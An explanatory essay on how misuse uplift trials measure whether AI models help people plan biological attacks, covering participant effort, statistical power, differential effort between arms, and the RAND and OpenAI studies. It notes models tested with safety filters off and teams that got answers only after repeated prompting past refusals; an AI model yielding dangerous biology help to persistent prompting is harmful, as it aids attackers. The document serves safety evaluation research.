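# Incentives, effort and simulated malice among paid participants in misuse uplift studies

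## What does a misuse uplift study measure, and who takes part?

A misuse uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon or carry out a comparable attack. The best-known studies concern biological weapons. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisers recruit people, give some of them a model and leave the rest with only the internet. They set everyone the same task and compare how well each group does. *Uplift* is how much better people perform with the model than similar people do without it.

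The participants are students, scientists and contractors who mean no harm, take part because they are paid, and stop when the session ends. The organisers want to learn what a *committed attacker* could do, meaning a person or group that wants to cause harm and will spend months or years on it. Nobody can recruit committed attackers for an experiment, so the organisers of every uplift study have to infer what attackers could do from what well-meaning substitutes did. The accuracy of that inference depends a good deal on how hard the substitutes work and how soon they give up.

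### The basic design

The internet-only group is there because so much biology is already public. Someone who writes a good plan with a chatbot might have written the same plan with a search engine, in which case the chatbot added nothing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explained that its own trials judge how much a model helps an attacker by comparing it with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

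One example is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran it in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models and 76 to a group without. Each group is an *arm* of the study, here called the model arm and the internet-only arm.

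Random assignment matters because people differ in talent, schooling and diligence. It spreads those differences across both arms, so a final gap too wide to be luck probably comes from the model. (If people chose their own arm, the keenest might all pick the model, and the effect of their keenness would look like uplift.) But randomisation only makes the arms comparable with each other, not with real attackers. If all 153 participants are less driven than a real attacker would be, even a perfect random draw will produce two arms that are equally short of motivation.

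In this trial, the internet-only arm could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked its access to AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. The model arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. All participants received four hours of training in how to use language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm.

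Organisers cannot ask people to build a weapon, so participants do a harmless task that stands in for part of the work. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus, which together model the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants were told the objective of each task but not how to reach it. Other studies involve no laboratory work. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of biology problems that participants solved at a computer. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and writing a plan does not test whether participants could carry it out.

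Whoever marks the results should not know which arm they came from, or their hopes and expectations will affect the marks. At Active Site, participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", and two coordinators who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed those from both arms together before anyone assessed them. Blind scoring probably matters even more for written plans, because their measure, the *plan quality score*, is a mark given by expert judges rather than an instrument reading. Organisers cannot blind the participants. People without a chatbot know they lack one, and may try less hard because the contest seems unfair, or harder out of pride. Either reaction makes effort differ between the arms, even though participants were assigned at random.

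That leaves the comparison itself. Write p<sub>M</sub> for the share of the model arm that succeeds and p<sub>I</sub> for the share of the internet-only arm. Researchers report uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

- difference = p<sub>M</sub> − p<sub>I</sub>
- ratio = p<sub>M</sub> / p<sub>I</sub>

When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core sequence of tasks, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.1. Success rates of 1% and 2.1% would give the same ratio, but in arms of 76 and 77 people that would mean roughly one success against one or two, a result indistinguishable from chance. The level of success therefore matters as well as the gap between the arms, and that level depends partly on how hard people try. For plan quality scores, researchers usually compare the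 arms by the difference between their average marks.

### Effort, persistence, motivation and simulated malice

"Trying hard" runs several things together, and they can come apart.

*Effort* is how much work and attention a participant puts into each hour of the task. *Persistence* is how long a participant continues and how many times they try again after failing. *Motivation* is the reason someone works hard or keeps going, which may be money, curiosity, a wish to please the organisers or, for an attacker, a wish to hurt people. *Simulated malice* means pretending, for an exercise, to have an attacker's aims.

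Suppose a homeowner offers a friend twenty dollars an hour to spend Saturday afternoon trying to get into the house without a key. Her effort is how closely she examines each door and window. Her persistence is whether she goes home after finding the fifth window locked or comes back on Sunday with a ladder. Her motivation is the money, and perhaps the fun of it. Simulated malice is whether she thinks like a burglar for the afternoon, for example by noticing when the neighbours go out, or by wondering where the jewellery is and how to carry a television down the street without drawing attention. She could work hard on the locks for four hours without thinking about the neighbours, even though a real burglar who was lazy about locks might think about them constantly.

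A paid participant can be in the friend's position, working hard for the money without ever thinking as an attacker would. How much this matters depends on the task. Growing cells in a dish takes effort and a lot of persistence, but no malice, real or simulated. Drafting an attack plan requires choosing among aims and methods, and a participant who treats the exercise as an essay question may choose what reads well over what would work. A lack of persistence therefore probably affects results mainly in laboratory trials, and a lack of malice mainly in planning exercises.

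The organisers also limit how long participants can persist. Hong and colleagues held 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked during those hours, but they were forbidden to study the subject at home. The ban was reasonable, because a participant in the internet-only arm who used ChatGPT in the evening would have spoiled the comparison. Still, it meant that even the most driven participant could not keep working outside the sessions, as a committed attacker would. Participants who had two days to produce an attack plan were under a much tighter limit.

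### Who takes part, and on what terms

Students are the easiest people to recruit. In Active Site's study, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biological subjects. Nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could join. According to the AI news site The Decoder, an early study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 undergraduates who had taken at least one biology course.

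Contractors are the other large source of participants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a summary of AI developers' disclosures, Anthropic found participants for its trial of weapon-acquisition planning through SepalAI and Mercor, firms that supply AI developers with people for data and evaluation work. The groups had eight to ten members, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. Scale AI, whose researchers worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, recruited people with a background in science and programming and others from the humanities, some of whom had evaluated language models before. People with that experience know how to get answers out of a chatbot. They may also have learned to treat a task as something to finish and move on from, but this is a guess that the recruitment details don't confirm.

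Some participants are employees. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) drew its participants from Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a wet laboratory. Researchers at the think tank RAND have played attackers in a planning exercise.

Payment terms also differ in what they reward. Hourly pay rewards being present. A fixed fee rewards finishing, and finishing sooner raises the pay per hour. A salaried employee earns the same whether the experiment goes well or badly. A completion bonus rewards staying to the end. Hong and colleagues combined hourly pay with a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which probably means completing the study rather than succeeding at the tasks. As research ethics requires, they also promised that anyone could withdraw and still be paid for the time already spent.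 A participant who quit therefore lost the bonus and the remaining wages. An attacker would care only about whether a plan would work, but none of these arrangements pays more for a plan that would.

### How the results enter safeguard decisions

Developers of AI models use uplift trials, along with other tests, to decide which protections a model needs. The trials have become more important as cheaper tests have become less informative. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, explained that companies used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as a sign that the risk was low. Models now beat the experts on most of those benchmarks. High scores can't show that the risk is low, but they also don't establish what a person could do with the model, so researchers have to test that with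 human participants.

In its 2026 documents, for example, Anthropic measures its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to weapons of a new kind.

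In June 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials for Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In one, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. In the other, ten chemists with doctorates worked alone on a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded the work. Because only three chemists worked without the model, one who was bored or busy that week would account for a third of the evidence about what people can do without it.

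Anthropic weighed these trials together with automated tests and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not reached CB-2, but acknowledged that the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Given this uncertainty, it released the version for general use, Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology and gave only vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. In September, it applied the same expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1, although it judged that model to be below CB-2.

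A trial that wrongly finds no uplift could still do damage, for two reasons. First, Anthropic wrote that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary", and a large, blinded, randomised trial that found no uplift would be about the strongest contrary evidence anyone could produce. Second, an error in the human trials of one model can pass unnoticed into the assessment of the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no uplift trials for that model because the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. The assessment relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5 instead.

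The opposite error also does harm, because overly strict filters block legitimate questions from biologists. But that error is easier to reverse, since a company can quickly loosen a filter but can't recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it run) are online for anyone to download.

The METR post also cautions that a trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well the participants draw it out. The post focuses on skill, since novices may be slow to learn what a chatbot is good for, but willingness to keep trying also matters. Undergraduates paid by the hour may stop after three failed attempts at something an attacker would try thirty times. The relevant attackers are also becoming harder to simulate. MCNAIR observed in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment that Anthropic already treats several of its models as useful to people with basic training,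 so its attention has moved to well-resourced teams of experts. A chemist hired for a few days is a poor substitute for such a team.

Paid participants may not work as hard or as long as a committed attacker would, and this can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If almost everyone in both arms gives up early, real uplift may not show up in the results. But a chatbot also saves labour, so participants who dislike the work may gain more from it than an attacker who would have found the same facts in a library anyway.

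## How can low effort in both arms hide real uplift?

If participants in both arms work at half the pace of a real attacker, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the shortfall cancels out only if a chatbot adds the same amount however hard people work. There are at least three other possibilities: the benefit may grow with effort, it may depend on how often people try again after failing, or the chatbot may do work that a lazy person would have left undone. The three illustrations below use invented numbers to show whether each assumption would raise or lower a result, and are not estimates of what any real chatbot does.

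### If the benefit grows with effort

People get more from a chatbot if they ask follow-up questions, check its answers and act on them than if they skim one reply. The simplest way to model this is to assume that the benefit is proportional to effort. If expert judges score attack plans, and the chatbot adds 1 point to the score of someone who works as hard as an attacker would, then it adds half a point for someone who works half as hard.

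A half-point difference is harder to detect than a one-point difference because marks vary between people for many reasons besides the chatbot. Suppose the marks have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. One arm can then score higher just because a few more able people were assigned to it, so researchers treat a difference as real only if it passes a threshold, usually the two-sided 5% significance level. If the chatbot had no effect, chance would produce a gap large enough to pass, in either direction, in only 5% of trials. *Statistical power* is the probability of passing the threshold when the chatbot does help. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect.

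The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ the true gain. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A gain of 1 point requires about 63 people per arm. A gain of half a point requires about 251, because halving δ quadruples the result.

Many uplift trials are far smaller than that. With 25 people per arm, the gap between arms must be at least about 1.1 points to be statistically significant. A true gain of 1 point produces a gap that large in about 42% of trials. If low effort reduces the true gain to half a point, only about 14% of trials detect it, and those trials overstate it, with a measured gain of at least 1.1 points, more than double the true one.

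*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* correctly notes that a larger study is more powerful, all else being equal, but recruiting more unmotivated people only gives a more precise estimate of the gain among unmotivated people. With 251 half-hearted participants per arm, organisers would probably detect the gain, but their estimate would centre on half a point when an attacker would gain a whole one.

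This illustration also assumes that low effort shrinks the gain but not the spread of marks. If low effort halved both, σ/δ would stay the same and the trial would lose no power, although the estimate would still be too low. I doubt the spread would shrink in proportion to the gain, since much of it probably comes from differences in talent and disagreement between judges.

Readers of a trial that found no effect need to know how large an effect it could have detected. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have enough power to detect. Hong and colleagues did so for the Active Site trial. They had planned for 90% power, but so few people in either arm finished the core tasks that they later estimated the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true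 doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (Odds are successes per failure, so 1 success in 5 tries is odds of 1 to 4.)

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of model access grows as people put in more time. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best answers at intervals during long sessions. On most of the benchmarks, scores in the model arm kept rising, while those in the internet-only arm stayed largely flat. Stopping everyone early would have hidden part of the gap. But time is not the same as effort, and the Active Site data give less support to the idea that uplift grows with effort. Among participants with access to the models, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used them and whether they succeeded at growing cells. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is wide enough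 to include both a reduction in the odds of success and a large increase.

### If success takes many attempts

Laboratory work tends to reward people who fail and try again. Imagine a project with three steps, all of which must succeed. Each attempt at a step works 10% of the time without a chatbot and 20% of the time with one. If p is the chance per attempt and k the number of attempts that someone will make at each step before giving up, the chance of finishing the whole project is

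[1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>]³

The term (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is the chance that every attempt at a step fails, so 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is the chance of getting through that step. Cubing this gives the chance of getting through all three steps.

| Attempts per step | Internet only | With chatbot | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 30.4% | 23.5 | 4.4 |
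| 10 | 27.6% | 71.1% | 43.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 67.8% | 96.6% | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 95.6% | over 99.9% | 4.3 | 1.05 |

The chatbot is equally good in every row. It doubles the chance of success on each attempt, and only the participants' patience changes.

If participants give up after two attempts, nearly everyone fails and the arms look alike, which is called a *floor effect*. With 75 people per arm, the organisers should expect zero or one success in the internet-only arm and three or four in the model arm. They would need roughly 250 people per arm to distinguish those rates with 80% power. If the same people made ten attempts at each step, fewer than 20 per arm would be enough.

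Impatience is only one cause of a floor effect. A task that is too difficult or a session that is too short also produces one, however keen the participants are, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show that people made little effort. Recording how far people get, instead of only whether they finish, is a partial remedy. Hong and colleagues split four of their tasks into smaller steps and found that a larger share of the model arm had completed 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, although the arms hardly differed in how many people finished the core tasks.

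In the last two columns of the table, participants who quit after two attempts show a difference of only 4 points but a ratio of nearly 7. The same trial could support the headline "AI makes success seven times as likely" or "AI makes almost no difference", so both figures are worth reporting. Zhang and colleagues' main result was that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by about 12 points, from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

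At forty attempts, nearly everyone succeeds with or without the chatbot, so a sufficiently stubborn attacker would hardly need AI to finish, but it would still save them time. If the chatbot raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%, the average number of attempts per step falls from ten to five, and a three-step project takes about 15 attempts instead of 30. If each attempt lasts a week, the attacker saves 15 weeks, during which they might have run out of money or been caught. A trial that recorded only whether people finished would not detect this saving.

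The other reason is that the formula assumes each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real people learn from failure, but they also repeat mistakes. Someone who has misunderstood an instruction may misunderstand it forty times. If a chatbot can point out the mistake and a search engine can't, the person without the chatbot stays stuck and the gap never closes. Great persistence would therefore make AI redundant only if trial and error would eventually solve the problem.

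So even when attackers are more persistent than participants, the trial can understate or overstate uplift, depending on how many attempts each group makes. If participants make two attempts and attackers would make ten, the trial shows a difference of 4 points when the relevant difference is more than 43. If participants make ten attempts and attackers would make forty, the trial shows 43 points when the relevant difference is 4.

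### If the chatbot does the work that people skip

Suppose a written plan has ten parts, each worth 1 point. An unmotivated paid participant completes four and leaves the rest thin or blank. With a chatbot, the same participant completes those four and asks it for the other six, half of which are good enough to count, so the mark rises from 4 to 7. A committed attacker would have completed nine parts alone, leaving the chatbot only one to help with, so the mark would rise from 9 to 9.5 on average.

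If people do a share e of the work themselves and the chatbot adequately does a share m of the rest, uplift is 10 × m × (1 − e) points, which falls as effort rises. In this example, the paid participants gain 3 points and the attacker gains half a point, so the trial overstates the attacker's uplift sixfold.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that many people in workplace trials of AI simply pasted in its responses, and suggests that the measured gains may come more from outsourcing than from better skills. An employer may not care about the distinction, but it matters in an uplift study because an attacker might have been willing to do the outsourced work without AI.

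Some parts of a plan require knowledge that a novice could not find or understand in any reasonable time. For those parts, e has an upper limit that effort can't raise, so the chatbot's contribution is real uplift for everyone. The substitution argument applies to drudgery such as searching, summarising and writing up. Two trials could show the same gain when one chatbot had supplied rare expertise and the other had saved bored participants an afternoon's reading.

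The same AI can also do both jobs, making effort more productive and making it easier to avoid. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) is a formal analysis of students who choose between doing a task themselves and handing it over to AI. A student who works gets

π(qx)<sup>η</sup>s<sup>1−η</sup> − x²/2

where x is effort, s is skill, q is the quality of the AI, π is the size of the reward, and η is how far the task depends on effort as opposed to skill. The term x²/2 is the cost of the effort. A student who delegates gets qπȳ, where ȳ is the output of an AI of the basic quality, q = 1, and bears no cost of effort.

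Better AI improves both options, but at different rates. If the student chooses the best level of effort, the payoff from working grows in proportion to q<sup>2η/(2−η)</sup> and the payoff from delegating in proportion to q, so the payoff from working grows faster only when η is above two-thirds. On these assumptions, a better model would encourage participants to work on a laborious task but to delegate one that depends mostly on know-how. Organisers would have to look at the task to know which effect to expect.

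### Do people ease off when AI helps them?

So far we have assumed that each person works equally hard with and without the chatbot. If access to AI changes how hard people work, the model arm and the internet-only arm differ in effort as well as in access to the tool.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 depending on accuracy, for judging 44 job applications. A quarter of them worked without AI. The others each saw recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. He theorized that people check a case themselves only when the risk of error from following the AI outweighs the effort of checking, so they should check less when the AI is better.

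The results only partly fit the theory. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about 1.5 seconds less, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those with the 75% AI spent 9 to 10 seconds more, a difference too large to put down to chance. His other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ reliably between the groups. The clearer finding is that mediocre AI made recruiters work harder than they would have alone, although the title suggests that good AI puts people to sleep.

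Laziness also doesn't explain the accuracy results very well. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the 85% AI and 75% with the 75% AI, and the difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. (On a finer scale that included recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, at the edge of statistical significance.) A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters lost accuracy by overruling good advice, apparently without examining the applications closely enough to know when the AI was wrong.

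If the theory is right, motivation matters more when people have good AI. Someone with a lot at stake will check advice that someone playing for a share of $20 will accept unchecked. In the ten-part example, suppose the paid participant relies on the chatbot and does only two parts instead of four. The chatbot then fills in half of the remaining eight, so the mark is 6 instead of 7 and the measured uplift falls from 3 points to 2. The trial still overstates the attacker's gain of half a point, but by less.

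*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems for a fixed fee and could skip any problem without penalty. Those given GPT-5 in a sidebar solved more problems and skipped fewer than those without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had just lost the AI skipped 20% of these and solved 57%, while people who had never had it skipped 11% and solved 74%.

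That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve a few early problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying from the AI. They repeated the experiment with a screening test that everyone took unaided. Those who had lost the AI again solved fewer problems (71% against 77%), but they skipped only slightly more (10% against 7%), a difference that could have been chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a clear difference in skipping (8% against 1%). In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers directly, and the loss of persistence was concentrated among them.

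The first phase of these experiments is closer to an uplift study, where nobody takes the chatbot away. People with AI gave up less in that phase, but typing "answer?" and copying the reply takes hardly any effort, so a low skip rate is weak evidence of how hard they were working. The second phase may be relevant to laboratory trials, where a chatbot can explain a procedure but the participant still has to carry it out by hand. Liu and colleagues tested people on arithmetic and reading for about 15 minutes, so it is an open question whether people used to instant answers lose patience at the bench.

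AI can also get people to do more work. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and Fong, 2026) studied 11 teaching assistants on a university course where writing personal feedback to students was optional. When they had AI drafts to start from, they gave feedback more often and at greater length, and spent more time on it in total. The drafts made it easier to start, and the teaching assistants then edited them. The sample is too small to show how large the effect is, but the result suggests that labour-saving tools don't always reduce labour. An unmotivated participant facing a blank page might respond to AI in the same way.

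### When one arm tries harder than the other

*Differential effort* is a difference in effort between the arms, and it can produce apparent uplift even when the model doesn't help. Suppose the chatbot in the three-step project is useless, so that every attempt has a 10% chance of success in both arms. People in the internet-only arm feel they got the worse deal and make only up to five attempts at each step. People in the model arm are pleased with their new tool and make up to ten. About 7% of the first arm and 28% of the second finish the project. The organisers would report an uplift of 21 percentage points, all of it due to the extra attempts.

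Unequal effort can also hide real uplift. Suppose the chatbot doubles the chance of success per attempt, but the internet-only arm is determined to show that it can manage without one and makes twenty attempts to the model arm's ten. The success rates are then 68% for the internet-only arm and 71% for the model arm. The gap is 3 points, when it would have been 43 if both arms had made the same number of attempts.

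Trial researchers have had names for these reactions for decades. *In randomization we trust?*, a review of trials that try to change people's behaviour, takes two of the names from the methodologists Cook and Campbell. *Resentful demoralisation* is when people in the control group (here, the internet-only arm) give up out of disappointment. *Compensatory rivalry* is when they try harder, particularly by getting help from outside the trial. *Action Plan to enhance self-management and early detection of exacerbations*, a trial of a self-care plan for patients with lung disease, lists both as threats to its own results, because demoralised controls can produce an apparent effect and compensating controls can dilute a real one.

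Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the disappointment comes after assignment. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives an example in which 100 people join a study comparing a drug with psychotherapy, and 80 of them want the drug. A random split leaves about 80% of the drug group pleased and about 80% of the therapy group disappointed. The preference is probably even more lopsided in an uplift study, because few people who sign up for an experiment on AI want to be assigned a search engine instead.

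When METR (2026) repeated an experiment on whether AI tools speed up software developers, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that this probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards, since those who refused were likely those whom AI helped most. Developers who turn down paid work to avoid the control condition are an extreme case, but some of those who accept the work presumably also dislike doing it without AI.

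*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in the internet-only arm may also use a chatbot after hours. If they do, that arm is no longer fully unaided, and the measured uplift shrinks.

Organisers should not try to remove every difference in effort between the arms. A chatbot may keep people going by getting them past an obstacle at which they would otherwise have quit. This is real uplift for a would-be attacker with little patience, perhaps the most important kind, though it adds little for a committed attacker who would have persisted anyway. Participants in the internet-only arm may also try less hard because they are disappointed not to have been given the chatbot. The resulting gap between the arms is not real uplift, because a real attacker without a chatbot has not just lost a draw for one. A trial that reports only final success rates cannot separate these two effects.

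### When does low motivation mean that a trial underestimates risk?

People often argue that a trial understates the real danger because paid participants try less hard than real attackers would. That conclusion follows only if attackers do try harder and a chatbot gives more uplift to people who try harder. The second premise usually goes unstated.

Without the second premise, the argument shows only that attackers would do better than participants in both arms. A determined attacker with a search engine may therefore already be more dangerous than the internet-only arm suggests. But this doesn't settle how much danger the chatbot adds, which a developer also needs to know when deciding whether to add filters to a model.

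The second premise holds if the benefit is proportional to effort. For repeated attempts, it holds if participants and attackers are both on the rising part of the table (up to roughly ten attempts per step with these numbers) and the organisers report differences. If they report ratios, the same impatient participants make the chatbot look more powerful than it would be for an attacker. The premise fails if attackers are persistent enough to succeed by trial and error anyway, or if the chatbot mostly does drudgery. A difference in effort between the arms can bias the result in either direction, and raising everyone's motivation may not remove that difference, because the internet-only arm still lacks a chatbot.

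One of the organisers of the Active Site trial acknowledged in a piece for METR that nobody yet knows whether trials like it overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. I think the answer probably differs by task. In a laboratory trial where most people fail, impatience is more likely to hide uplift, because most participants are already close to the lowest possible score. In a planning exercise that lasts a day or two, where a chatbot can write most of the document that judges mark, boredom in the internet-only arm is more likely to inflate the measured uplift.

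## How hard did paid participants work on attack-planning tasks?

Organisers of attack-planning studies have published very little about effort. Readers have to infer it from the hours participants spent, the state of the plans they submitted and what they told the organisers afterwards. The two oldest studies, by RAND and OpenAI, tested models from 2023, so their findings about AI are out of date. They are still useful for understanding participants, because people who have to plan an attack they would never carry out probably behave much the same now as they did then.

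### RAND's seven-week exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported on 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, who played attackers in three-person teams called cells. Twelve cells each took one of four scenarios, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company, and planned a biological attack to suit that group's aims and means. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had a language model with its safeguards in place.

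The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. No later planning trial by an AI developer allowed nearly as much time, but 80 hours averages about 11 hours a week, so most members presumably fitted the exercise around other work. Mouton and colleagues list "disparate research deadlines and commitments" among the reasons why the plans differed so much. They collected activity logs but published only the 80-hour cap, so a cell's members may have worked 240 hours in total or a fraction of that. They did not publish pay terms either, but the participants were professional researchers, so they probably drew their normal salaries and earned nothing extra for a better plan.

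Four experts in biology and four in security marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The viability score is the geometric mean of the biology and operations marks (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. Plans from cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from internet-only cells, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7.

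The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario seems to have resisted its assignment. It spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which no other cell did. It scored 2.99, while the two cells with models in the same scenario scored 4.22 and 3.37. Mouton and colleagues suspected it had underperformed, partly because it got the lowest biology mark of the four internet-only cells even though the judges considered the first scenario the hardest biologically.

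| Scenario | Internet only | Average of the two model cells | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.43 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 4.18 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.81 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 3.80 | +0.81 |
| All four | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 |
| Without scenario 4 | 3.70 | 3.14 | −0.56 |

(Small mismatches come from rounding. Mouton and colleagues did not calculate the last row, but it follows from their scores.)

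Leaving out the fourth scenario moves the difference from −0.22 to −0.56. That shift of 0.34 points is larger than the effect the study reported, and it may be due to the attitude of three people. If their cell did try less hard than the others, its results made the models look better than they were.

Dropping the whole scenario is crude, though, because it also discards two fairly good plans by cells with models. Mouton and colleagues also could not rule out that the models really helped more in that scenario. A milder correction keeps the scenario but gives the reluctant cell a score of 3.70, the average of the other internet-only cells. The difference is then −0.40. None of these figures shows that the models made plans worse, because an exercise of this size could only detect differences of about 1 point.

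Disputing a premise doesn't prove that the cell was slacking, either. It may have worked for weeks, concluded that the aim was unachievable and said so, as a good researcher would. A real group that reached the same conclusion could pick a different aim, but the cell had to hand in a plan for the original one.

By contrast, a cell that RAND added late, after seeing the others struggle to get useful help from the models, scored 5.24 on the third scenario, the highest of all 15 cells. An ordinary cell with the same scenario and model scored 3.24. The added cell's members were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or military-style operations. Mouton and colleagues said the members' skill with language models did not explain the result, and attributed the biology mark mainly to "diligent reading and adept interpretation" of the published scientific literature.

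The score of 5.24 should be adjusted downward. Only four experts marked the plan, and it was not included in the two-day meeting where the judges discussed and revised their marks. Those revisions lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put this plan at about 4.7, below the best of the ordinary cells (5.11) but still about a point and a half above the cell with the same scenario and model.

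It is hard to say how much of that lead came from effort. The researchers' explanation, that the team was "diligent" and "adept", combines effort with ability. They reached it afterwards, from chat logs and conversations with the team, and did not publish the hours it had worked. Still, if three people with no biology background could produce one of the best biology sections by reading papers, the internet-only cells had probably not found everything useful online. A patient attacker without AI would then do better than the study's baseline, which leaves less for a model to add.

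The two remaining extra cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25 with models, among the lowest marks in the exercise. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had a model. Who is in a cell determines how hard it works as well as how much expertise it has.

The debriefings also give some evidence of how persistent the cells were. One cell found its model "hard to even use as a research assistant" and went back to Google. Another said that its model sometimes answered only on the fourth or fifth attempt, and wished it were faster. With the safeguards on, the help a cell received depended partly on how much frustration it would tolerate, so a more persistent user might have got more out of the same model. Some cells also doubted that they could achieve their objective and planned for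 a lesser one.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time, skill, resources or "elevated motivations" might achieve what their teams did not. Yet they suggest that future studies demand less of participants' time, for example by supplying background information or an initial idea for the attack. This would make larger studies affordable, make the plans easier to compare, and remove some of the slow early work, where people's patience differs most.

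### Two unused hours at OpenAI

OpenAI published its study of GPT-4 in the same month. Its 50 biologists and 50 students worked alone on five written tasks, each covering one stage of creating a biological threat. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and worked at a secure site where supervisors watched their screens and had taken away their phones. The students used the standard version. (They were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.)

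Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. With 25 people per arm, the study could distinguish only a large gain from chance, and neither gain was significant under the stricter threshold used when researchers test many differences at once. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without that correction. It also argued that conventional statistics are designed mainly to limit false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may do far more harm.

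Each of the 100 participants had five hours, and only 2 failed to finish in time. The median biologist finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16, so most participants left more than an hour and a half unused. The limit hardly constrained them, and giving them ten hours might have changed very little. OpenAI nevertheless listed the limit as a weakness of the study because attackers do not work under one.

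Participants who stopped early may have finished. Each task was a specific request that took about 20 to 30 minutes, and someone who has answered a question as well as they can has no obvious reason to stay. Low marks don't rule this out, because a participant who missed an early step received no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. A careful answer could therefore get a low mark because of a single mistake that the participant had no way of noticing.

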